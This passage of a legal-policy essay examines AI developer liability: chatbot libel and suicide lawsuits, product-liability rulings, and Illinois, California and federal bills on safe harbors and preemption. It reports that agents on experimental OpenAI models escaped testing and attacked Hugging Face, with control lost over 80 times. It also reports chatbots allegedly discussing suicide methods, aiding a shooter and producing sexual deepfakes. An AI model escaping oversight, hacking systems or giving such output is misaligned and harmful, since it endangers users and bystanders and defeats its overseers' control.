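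Compulsory insurance does not require a liability cap, however. Most American drivers must carry a minimum amount of insurance, but they remain liable for damage above it. Congress could require AI developers to buy as much coverage as insurers will sell and leave them liable for the rest. The policy limit would cap what the insurer pays, while the developer's own assets would still be at stake.

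## What AI developers can be sued for now

No American statute gives AI developers a general shield from liability, so people have sued them for libel, negligence, defective design, deception and, most recently, hacking. Most rulings so far come from the first stage of a case, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could justify a trial.

### Who wrote the chatbot's words?

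Some developers argue that Section 230 already protects them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the dispute is over whether a model's output is information from another provider, which the law covers, or the developer's own speech.

The developers' best argument is that a model writes only in answer to a prompt and learned from text that other people wrote. Courts have protected recommendation tools partly because the tools treat all content alike, and a chatbot also works the same way whatever its user wants. In the magazine Reason, Eric Goldman suggested that the law might treat the user and the model as "some kind of co-creators". That would probably not help the developer, because a company loses protection for content it is responsible for creating even "in part".

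The opposing argument is that when a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, nobody else has written the accusation. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect chatbots, according to GZERO Media, but that case was about YouTube's recommendations.

In March 2026, a federal court in California considered claims against Meta over fraudulent investment ads that scammers had allegedly made with its AI tools. The judge imagined a scammer asking for an ad that promised huge weekly returns, and the tool adding a line like "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" That wording, the judge wrote, "was all Meta", so Section 230 did not bar the claims at that stage. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, point out that a company that creates a false ad itself can be liable without knowing about the fraud, whereas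 one that merely helps a fraudster is liable only if it knew.

Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) contrasts this with a 2024 ruling that a platform keeps its protection when it uses AI to moderate posts. Courts seem to be distinguishing tools that sort other people's words from tools that write new ones. A summary of customer reviews falls in between. By February 2026, no court had explicitly applied Section 230 to a generative model's output, according to a Daily Journal article by a lawyer whose firm is suing Google over such output. The question was still open in August, and no appeals court appears to have answered it since.

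Plaintiffs can lose even when Section 230 doesn't block their claims. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement, partly because the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. The activist Robby Starbuck has got further in his suit against Google, whose Bard chatbot allegedly accused him of sexual assault. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a Delaware judge let the case proceed in July on ordinary libel principles. Starbuck also claims, citing the chatbot's own output, that Google deliberately biased the model against him. The judge called this theory sensational but would not reject it before seeing evidence.

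A Munich court has gone further than the American courts. It held that Google's AI search summaries are Google's own content and ordered the company to stop spreading false claims about two publishers through them, Techdirt reported.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability usually applies only to products, and American courts have long resisted treating ideas as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two mushroom pickers who had relied on an encyclopedia, eaten a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The court held that the book's contents were not a product, though it suggested that software might be one.

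*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major test of liability for chatbots. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a fictional character on the chatbot app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about alleged design defects, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. A similar distinction let parents sue over Snapchat's speed filter.

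Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but the judge was not ready to call the output speech at that stage. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court also found it plausible that the company owed users a duty of care because the risks of humanlike chatbots were foreseeable. Google stayed in the case as an alleged supplier of the underlying technology, a role similar to DuPont's in the jaw implant lawsuits.

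In late 2025, Character.AI stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury heard the evidence, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They claimed defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair business practices. They argued that OpenAI had built the chatbot to encourage emotional dependence and had rushed its safety testing.

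OpenAI denied causing the death of the Raines' son. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had evaded its safeguards and broken its terms of use, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years. It also invoked Section 230. The misuse defence has a weakness, because manufacturers usually have to plan for foreseeable misuse. Tesla's manual had warnings, but the Florida jury still assigned the company a third of the responsibility. The causation defence is harder to answer, because a family has to show that a troubled teenager would probably have lived if the chatbot had behaved differently. The Raines' case still appears to be pending.

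Many similar suits followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's suit blaming the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. The plaintiff in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* says bad medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted 13 new complaints on October 13 and 14 in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Four came from Tech Justice Law, a legal group that had already worked with other lawyers to file a dozen. A California court is handling many of the private cases together.

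Eight of the 13 came from state attorneys general. Florida had sued first, in June, on claims including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). In September it also asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, which could cost the company far more than a fine.

The eight later suits mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and other users that its products were safe when it knew otherwise. A state that sues over a misleading statement generally does not have to prove that the chatbot caused anyone's death, which is the hardest problem in the Raine case. OpenAI now has to defend against similar claims in nine state courts, so winning one case would not end the others.

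### When the victim is a stranger

The widow of a person killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Unlike a user, who accepts the developer's terms and can stop using the chatbot, the victims had no choice about its use. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn anyone. The widow replied in October that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

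American law does not usually require anyone to prevent someone else's crime, but it makes exceptions for special relationships. In 1976, California's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. A chatbot developer is not a therapist, but it can search conversations for threats, whereas a gun maker cannot monitor how a gun is used after selling it. British Columbia relies on that ability in its suit over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the province alleges that OpenAI could have prevented the shooting by warning police about the attacker's use of ChatGPT. If courts accept such a duty, developers will have a reason to report more users to the police, including many who would never hurt anyone.

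Plaintiffs must also prove that the crime would probably not have happened without the chatbot. Suppose 100 attackers get help from chatbots, and 30 of the attacks would not have happened otherwise. If nobody can tell which 30, the chance that the chatbot made the difference is 30% in each case. Courts require more than 50%, so all 100 families lose and the developers pay nothing for the 30 attacks. If 60 of the attacks would not have happened otherwise, all 100 families could win, and the developers would pay for 40 attacks that would have happened anyway. The economic model requires damages to match the harm, and in both cases they do not.

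Causation is much easier to prove when the output itself is the injury. Women whose faces appeared in sexual images made by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, have brought a proposed class action in California. Users asked for the images, but Grok produced them. In September a judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

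### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards it uses in its public models, and that it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face reported it.

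OpenAI was running its own test, with no criminal user involved, so the ordinary duty to avoid harming others should apply. Nobody disputes whose agents broke in. The difficult questions are what OpenAI knew and what kind of loss the victim suffered.

| Who could act | Legal route | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Negligence | California courts rarely let strangers recover purely financial losses |
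| Hugging Face | California's computer crime law, which lets victims claim damages | Proving that OpenAI acted knowingly |
| Federal prosecutors | The federal hacking law | Proving that OpenAI intended the access |
| An advocacy group | California's unfair competition law | Showing that the group itself lost money or property |
| California | Public nuisance and unfair competition | Proving harm to the public, or misleading statements |

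In August, a federal appeals court ruled in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity that a shopping agent is "a tool, not a person" under the federal hacking law. The court rejected Amazon's argument that Perplexity was the one entering its site and placed responsibility on the user who had sent the agent there. In the Hugging Face attack, the only candidate for responsibility is OpenAI. But its staff did not decide to break in, and Techdirt reports that commentators generally think charges are unlikely.

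Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in September. It relies partly on a California law, in force since January, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm", but it still has to prove the rest of its case. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers knew of the access or were wilfully blind to it (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The state's complaint says that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of the agents' escape; if it missed them, it was careless rather than knowing. LASST is seeking an injunction, not damages. It says it lost dozens of hours of staff time briefing people about the attack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

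On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the company's position as "every major lab faces the problem." The complaint about fairness is reasonable, but it is a poor defence because courts can find an entire industry's practice negligent, as they did with the tugboats that lacked radios.

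The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. It would be $200,000 if the court counted one for each of 80 incidents, and $25 billion if it counted one for each of ten million misled users.

Hugging Face itself, the obvious plaintiff, had not sued by early October, and the companies do not appear to have settled. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that there were "structural reasons" for this, and a platform that works with AI developers may well not want to sue one. The attack is close to the kind of near miss for which Weil wants juries to award punitive damages, but Weil's proposal requires a victim who is willing to sue for damages.

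### Europe's broader definition of a product

American judges are deciding case by case whether strict product liability applies to AI systems, but the European Union has settled the question by statute. From December 9, 2026, its new Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to software, including AI systems, however the customer receives it. The directive covers medically recognized psychological harm as well as physical injury, and does not cap damages. If a developer refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Developers remain responsible for faults that arise after the sale if they still control the software, for example through updates.

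A European family in the Raines' position would therefore not have to argue about whether ChatGPT is a product. But the Directive lets only individuals claim, and only for injury, damaged property or lost data, so it does not cover libel or purely financial losses. Hugging Face could not claim under it, both because it is a company and because OpenAI had not put the experimental models on the market.

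The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people suing over a developer's carelessness by letting courts presume, in some cases, that the carelessness caused the harm. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so these claims still depend on each country's own rules. Developers may be more likely to lose a case in Europe than in America, but a loss in Europe may cost them less because courts there rarely award punitive damages.

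### Are developers where vaccine makers were?

Two companies had quit making the DTP vaccine before Congress acted, and the last remaining maker estimated its liability at 200 times its annual sales. For an AI developer with $10 billion in sales, the same ratio would mean $2 trillion in claims. Nothing in the court record comes near that amount. Anthropic settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion but kept releasing models.

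Developers have withdrawn from particular uses but not from the market. Character.AI gave up open-ended chats with minors and kept its adult users, whereas a maker of childhood vaccines could not stop serving children without leaving the market. If those chats did more harm than good, liability worked as intended. Developers may be catching up with vaccine makers only in the number of suits, which peaked at about 200 a year for makers of the DTP vaccine. Claims that OpenAI would survive could ruin a start-up with few assets. But the leading developers cannot yet argue, as vaccine makers did, that lawsuits are about to deprive the public of their product.

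This assessment relies on an incomplete record, because confidential settlements hide what developers pay. Suppose ten families sue a company, which settles the four strongest cases for $20 million each and wins five of the other six in court. Someone who read only the judgments would learn that the company lost one case in six, but not that it paid $80 million in settlements. Settlements can also keep internal documents out of public view and leave unresolved whether the chatbot caused the death. Insurers then have less information when they set prices, and a developer that asks Congress for protection can describe its legal costs without much risk of contradiction. The state suits may reveal more, because attorneys general usually publish their settlements, as they did with Meta's.

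## Bills to protect AI developers, and bills to expose them

In 2026 AI developers could not show that lawsuits were driving their products off the market, but legislators had already written several bills to shield them from liability. Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, introduced the boldest of these, SB 3444, in February 2026. It would have freed developers from liability for some of the worst accidents their models could cause.

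### What SB 3444 offered

The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of computing. It protected their developers from liability for "critical harm", which meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm also had to occur because someone used the model to make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or because the model acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

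Under the bill, a developer would have owed nothing for such harm if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Victims of a developer that was careless but not reckless would therefore have had no claim against it, and the bill offered no other compensation, since it created no fund and required no insurance.

Under SB 3444, protection would have begun only once the harm reached a threshold. Suppose a model acting on its own disables hospital equipment because its developer was careless, and a court values each death at $10 million. If 99 people die and nobody else is seriously hurt, the developer owes $990 million. If 100 people die, it owes nothing. With a liability cap at the same level, the developer would still owe about $1 billion after any larger disaster. The nuclear cap removes an owner's liability-based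 reason to stop an accident from getting worse, whereas a developer under SB 3444 would have saved money if the accident got worse.

The shield would not have affected the main lawsuits against developers so far. Each suicide lawsuit concerns one person, a human carried out the Florida State University shooting with an ordinary weapon, and the attack on Hugging Face presumably caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

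The conditions were easy to meet. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of seven topics, such as testing, cybersecurity and the developer's own danger thresholds. One topic was "whether and how" outsiders would assess the model, so a developer could comply by writing that they would not. The developer could also redact trade secrets. It had to follow the protocol before releasing the model, but the bill did not clearly make protection depend on following the protocol after release, when the promised monitoring would matter. The developer did not need new documents if it foresaw no material difference between a new model and one it had already evaluated.

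A developer could also qualify by complying with another state's "substantially similar" rules. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, already required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports. If a court had found that law similar enough, those developers would have received immunity in Illinois without publishing anything new.

Two other routes required somewhat more. A developer that had produced a protocol could agree to follow the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or let a federal agency study and evaluate its models. The second route would at least have given outsiders access to the models, although the agency did not have to conclude that they were safe.

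The shield would have applied only to claims under Illinois law, so victims elsewhere might have sued under their own states' laws. It would also have ended once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers, even if those requirements included no protection from lawsuits.

### OpenAI's support and retreat

A state senate subcommittee led by Cunningham discussed the bill on April 9. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified for it. According to PPC Land (2026), she warned against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and said state laws could work if they led towards a common federal system. A company spokesperson said OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm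 while letting people and businesses use the technology.

Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic competes with OpenAI and promotes itself as the more careful company, so it had something to gain from the disagreement. But the bill would have given Anthropic the same immunity, which makes its opposition more credible than a rival's criticism usually is.

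Cunningham backed away from his text within a week of the hearing, telling Politico it was "highly unlikely that the final product will include sweeping liability relief". OpenAI did the same in May. The AI policy newsletter Transformer published part of Niedermeyer's new written testimony to the state senate in *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*: "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She explained that OpenAI had backed the bill as a step towards coordinated national standards, and that some people had taken its silence on the safe harbor as an endorsement.

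That explanation is hard to reconcile with SB 3444, because without the safe harbor the bill would have done little more than forbid false statements in one kind of certificate. It did not require developers to publish a safety protocol, and a developer that published nothing would only have gone without immunity.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's account, though. In August 2025, its chief global affairs officer wrote to California's governor. The letter, Lehane (2025), *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked for something close to SB 3444's European and federal routes. OpenAI may have cared mainly about those routes and accepted the immunity as a bonus. Either way, it testified for a bill whose central provision was a liability shield, then gave up on that provision about a month later, after heavy criticism.

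The Illinois Senate never voted on the bill. The bill's official history, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), lists four committee deadlines between March and May. The bill went back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, the date of the last deadline.

### The law Illinois passed instead

By then OpenAI and Anthropic were both supporting SB 315, a safety bill sponsored by Senator Mary Edly-Allen. In a May newsletter, *Intelligence as a Utility*, OpenAI praised the bill's focus on the most capable models and the gravest harms, and noted its requirement for independent audits. The bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

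Illinois's new *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies mainly to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. From 2028 they must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they did. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on its findings. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that no other state requires such audits every year.

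Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, but its duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws, and it does not limit existing rights or remedies. An injured person could still sue for negligence and might use an auditor's criticism as evidence. A developer could cite a clean audit in its defence, but the jury would not have to accept it.

Those lawsuits remain important because the Act's penalties are small for a company with billions in revenue, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audits are also limited. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which helped shape the law, told Dougherty that an auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own plan, so a developer could pass and still release a dangerous model.

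SB 315 handles unreleased models better than SB 3444 does. SB 3444 tied its documents to a model's release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models. Under SB 315, a large developer must address risks from its own use of its models in its plan and regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks. OpenAI still might not have had to report an attack like that one, because loss of control is reportable only if someone is hurt or killed, though a separate provision covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

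SB 315 also provides much of the coordination with federal rules that OpenAI had asked for, but without the immunity. A developer can comply by following a federal standard that the state has approved as equally strict, including on audits.

### Protection in return for disclosure or a certificate

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It proposed a narrower federal safe harbor, covering errors by AI tools that doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals use while serving clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a specification of how it intended the model to behave and a model card describing how it trained and tested the model and where the model fails. It would have to update both within about a month of finding a significant new type of failure. The bill would not protect reckless or fraudulent developers.

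Lummis argued that this was not blanket immunity, because professionals would learn enough about the tools to use them sensibly. The idea resembles a rule for prescription drugs, under which a manufacturer usually has to warn the doctor rather than the patient. It works best when the professional can catch the error, as when a lawyer can look up a case that an AI model cites.

Suppose instead that a hospital's AI tool misses a tumour that most radiologists would also have missed. Under Lummis's RISE Act, the patient could not sue the developer, and would probably lose a suit against the radiologist, who was not careless. The patient would then get no compensation, even if a cheap improvement to the tool would have caught the tumour. Publishing the tool's error rate would not have helped this patient much.

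California's SB 813, introduced by state senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, relied on inspection instead of disclosure. Under the original bill, the state's attorney general would have approved private organisations to set safety standards and certify AI models that met them. Certification would have been voluntary. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its developer would have had special protection in court.

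A certificate is a better condition for protection than a document the developer writes itself, if the certifier is strict. But developers would choose among certifiers, so one that refused too many applications could lose customers to a more lenient one. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a lax certifier, but that might happen only after a certified model had hurt people. SB 813 did not become law in 2025.

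Andrew Freedman co-founded Fathom, the nonprofit behind the idea. He hoped other states would copy McNerney's voluntary reviews and create a policy that could be "national, even if it's not federal", according to the California State Senate's *In The News*. Connecticut's legislature passed a bill in 2026 for a voluntary pilot of similar organisations. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called a federal standard that shields developers from most liability the "lowest-hanging fruit" for the industry to unite behind, according to the same California page. OpenAI hired Ball as its head of strategic futures in June 2026, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, a month after disowning the Illinois safe harbor.

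Texas's 2025 AI law created a safe harbor for companies that follow a recognised federal framework for managing AI risks. They can use it as a defence when the attorney general accuses them of breaking that law, but not when an injured person sues them for negligence.

### Would preemption stop lawsuits?

Most of the recent federal fights over AI have been about preemption. Supporters of preemption usually say they are targeting state AI statutes, such as SB 315, but a broadly worded bill could also block tort claims.

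Two Supreme Court cases show how the wording of a federal statute can determine which state lawsuits it blocks. In the balloon catheter case, the Court counted a jury's verdict among the state "requirements" that federal law barred. In 2002, it had ruled the other way for the family of a woman killed by a motorboat's propeller. The federal boating statute overrode any state "law or regulation" on boat safety, which the Court read as covering statutes and official rules but not judge-made tort law. A clause in the statute preserving ordinary liability supported that reading. A bill that overrides state "requirements" for AI without such a clause could therefore block far more lawsuits than its supporters mention.

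In May 2025 a House committee added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a large budget bill. About 40 attorneys general objected, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Coalition* (2025). The House text barred states from imposing civil liability on AI systems, among other things, but exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable technology. It would therefore have blocked a state law that made only AI developers strictly liable, but probably not an ordinary negligence suit.

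The Senate removed the ban on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1. Opposition to the ban was weaker than that vote suggests, because Republican Senator Ted Cruz, its main advocate, voted to remove it after a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn collapsed. The vote is also weak evidence about liability shields, since much of the debate was over state laws on children's safety and deepfakes.

**The executive order.** Republicans tried again that November, this time with the annual defence bill as a possible vehicle (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress left the provision out. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states that had them.

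A president cannot cancel state law by executive order, so the order did not take away anyone's right to sue. It may still have pressured state legislatures. Colorado scaled back its AI law in May 2026 after federal litigation, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), but Illinois still passed SB 315.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". It also recommended barring states from penalising developers when other people use their models to break the law. This second recommendation is the closest the administration has come to proposing a shield like the gun industry's. If "penalise" included damages, a law based on it could block suits like the one over the Florida State University shooting.

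**The Great American AI Act.** On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the bill. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

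News reports presented the draft as a limit on state regulation, not on lawsuits. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) said the draft targeted state laws "related to AI development". That phrase would plainly cover SB 315. It might also cover a claim that a company tested a chatbot badly before releasing it, since testing is part of development, but this is less clear. Adding a sentence that preserves existing remedies, as SB 315 does, would remove the doubt.

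Trahan's involvement annoyed Democratic leaders, who hoped to write their own bill after the midterm elections, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Transformer also argues that, because of SB 315, safety groups would no longer give up state laws in return for transparency alone. The federal draft appeared about a week after the Illinois House passed SB 315, and it included audits.

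John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, has been negotiating a separate bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. As of September, the draft would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

A federal duty of care could help or hurt plaintiffs. If injured people could sue when a company breached it, they would gain a claim in every state. If only officials could enforce it and the bill also displaced state tort law, it would work as a liability shield, but developers would have to accept government control over releases, which is a much heavier burden than the conditions in SB 3444.

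A narrower bill on children's safety, the federal KIDS Act, could also affect liability. In May a bipartisan group of attorneys general opposed it, warning that it would override state laws on harms to minors, including harms from AI, while protecting technology companies from accountability (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Supports Stronger Online Protections*, 2026). Attorneys general enforce many of those laws, so overriding them would take away some of their own power.

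### Bills that would make developers easier to sue

Other legislators want developers to face more lawsuits. In September 2025, Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, two weeks after parents who blamed chatbots for their children's deaths testified to a Senate subcommittee. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken promises about what a system does. Companies could not use their terms of service to take those rights away.

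The bill would settle the question that the judge in *Garcia* could answer only for part of one app. It would override only state laws that conflict with it, so states could add further protections. Families would still have to prove causation.

Blackburn combined the two approaches in a draft released in March 2026. It would override state laws on catastrophic AI risks but create product-liability claims against developers, impose a duty of care and repeal Section 230. It would also preserve general laws, including judge-made tort law. This combination makes sense if the complaint is about conflicting regulations, because developers would get one set of safety rules and victims would keep their claims. By June, Blackburn was negotiating with the White House over a package that would preempt some state law in exchange for protections for children and against deepfakes. It is unclear how much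 of the draft's product liability would survive in that package.

Trahan, the co-author of the Great American AI Act, has also proposed wider liability in the CLAIM Act. In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, senators proposed holding developers responsible when their models hack into other people's systems. Such a rule could remove the need to prove intent, which is the main obstacle under existing hacking laws.

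States have tried several versions of their own:

| State proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3502 | Apply product-liability claims to AI developers, and to businesses that substantially change or deliberately misuse a system |
| Illinois SB 3368 | Make companies liable when a chatbot's wrong or dangerous information causes physical or financial harm |
| Rhode Island S 358 | Make developers strictly liable to people who were not using the model, if it did something that would be a wrong by a human and no user intended it |
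| California AB 316 (law since January 2026) | Stop defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously |

The first Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), closely resembles the AI LEAD Act. The second would go further than ordinary tort law. Under it, if a chatbot gave a million people a wrong tax deadline and each paid a $50 penalty, the company could owe $50 million, no matter how careful it had been. The bill's sponsor, Republican senator Sue Rezin, said companies should not be able to "hide behind a computer algorithm" (Schweikert, 2026, *Amid artificial intelligence explosion, lawmakers debate best path to regulate*).

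The Rhode Island bill fits the economic argument better because it focuses on bystanders. Gabriel Weil, who proposed punitive damages for near misses, has worked with legislators in Rhode Island and New York on bills to increase developers' liability.

Industry groups objected to treating AI as a product. At the Illinois hearing, Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association said that AI systems keep changing in response to what users type, and that liability for the ideas they produce would violate the First Amendment. Her First Amendment argument is much weaker against design claims like those that survived in *Garcia*.

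### The argument over safe harbors

Supporters of protection most often ask for one set of rules across states. Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, a trade group, told Illinois senators that differing state laws are especially hard on smaller companies, and that Illinois could become a "compliance outlier" that some companies would leave. He also asked for "clear incentives for responsible behavior" instead of one compliance regime for everybody. A well-designed safe harbor is meant to provide such incentives.

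The worry about conflicting state rules is reasonable but easy to overstate. California, New York and Illinois, which account for about 40% of the American AI market by Illinois lawmakers' estimate, have adopted similar laws for frontier developers. Some differences remain. California, for example, allows 15 days to report a serious incident, while Illinois and New York allow 72 hours, but a company that reports within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. Small companies are mostly exempt from these laws. Differences between state laws don't require immunity either, since carmakers and drug companies sell nationwide while facing 50 versions of tort law.

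Another argument for shielding developers is that it would encourage openness. A company that expects to be sued has a reason not to write down what it knows about its model's faults, because plaintiffs can demand the documents. The bill Lummis introduced in June 2025 offered developers protection in exchange for publishing this information. That might have been a good trade at the time, since no state required frontier developers to publish safety plans. California and New York enacted such requirements within months, and Illinois added audits. Legislators now have less reason to offer immunity in exchange for disclosure, though they could still use it to obtain information that these laws let companies redact.

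Critics of SB 3444 focused on how little it required of developers. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for very dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the defendant's state of mind, whereas this bill would have made victims prove intent or recklessness. Weil called it "pretty indefensible" to give developers near-total protection in exchange for meeting a weak requirement. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time".

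A safe harbor would answer most of these objections if it required strong outside testing, covered only what the testers had examined and came with a compensation fund. No prominent AI bill does all of this. Bullock suggested starting with compulsory insurance. Weil warned against copying the nuclear scheme's government backing without its regulation, because engineers largely know how to prevent reactor accidents and nobody has comparable knowledge about AI.

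Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who had earlier argued that tort law should mainly fill gaps, told the Illinois senators that ordinary lawsuits "absolutely are not enough" as AI systems grow more powerful. But he also called such lawsuits an essential basis for any later laws. Someone can doubt that lawsuits will prevent a catastrophe and still see little reason to abolish them before a regulator is in place.

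### Where the bills stood in December 2026

| Measure | Form | What developers would do in return | Harms or claims affected | Main supporters | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Safe harbor | Publish a safety protocol and report | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | Cunningham; OpenAI, which disowned the safe harbor in May | No vote; returned to committee |
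| RISE Act | Safe harbor | Publish a model card and specification | Errors in professional work | Lummis | Not enacted |
| California SB 813, 2025 version | Safe harbor | Obtain a private certificate | Injuries and property damage | McNerney, Fathom | Not enacted |
| Ten-year moratorium | Preemption | Nothing | State AI laws; most ordinary tort claims spared | House Republicans, Cruz | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
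| Great American AI Act | Three-year preemption | Undergo audits | State laws on AI development; effect on tort claims uncertain | Obernolte, Trahan | Draft |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar bill | Preemption | Accept a duty of care and possible blocking of models | State AI laws; effect on tort claims uncertain | Its three negotiators | Under negotiation |
| Blackburn's draft | Preemption and wider liability | Accept a duty of care and product claims | State laws on catastrophic risk; ordinary tort claims preserved | Blackburn | Draft; talks with the White House |
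| AI LEAD Act | Wider liability | Not applicable | Product claims over AI systems | Durbin, Hawley | Not enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 | Regulation without a shield | Not applicable | Existing claims preserved | OpenAI, Anthropic, safety groups | Law |

OpenAI has continued to support regulation since its retreat in Illinois. In September it backed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments, and asked Congress for mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Supporting regulation is compatible with wanting a liability shield later, since a company that follows demanding federal rules can argue, as Medtronic did, that juries should not add to them.

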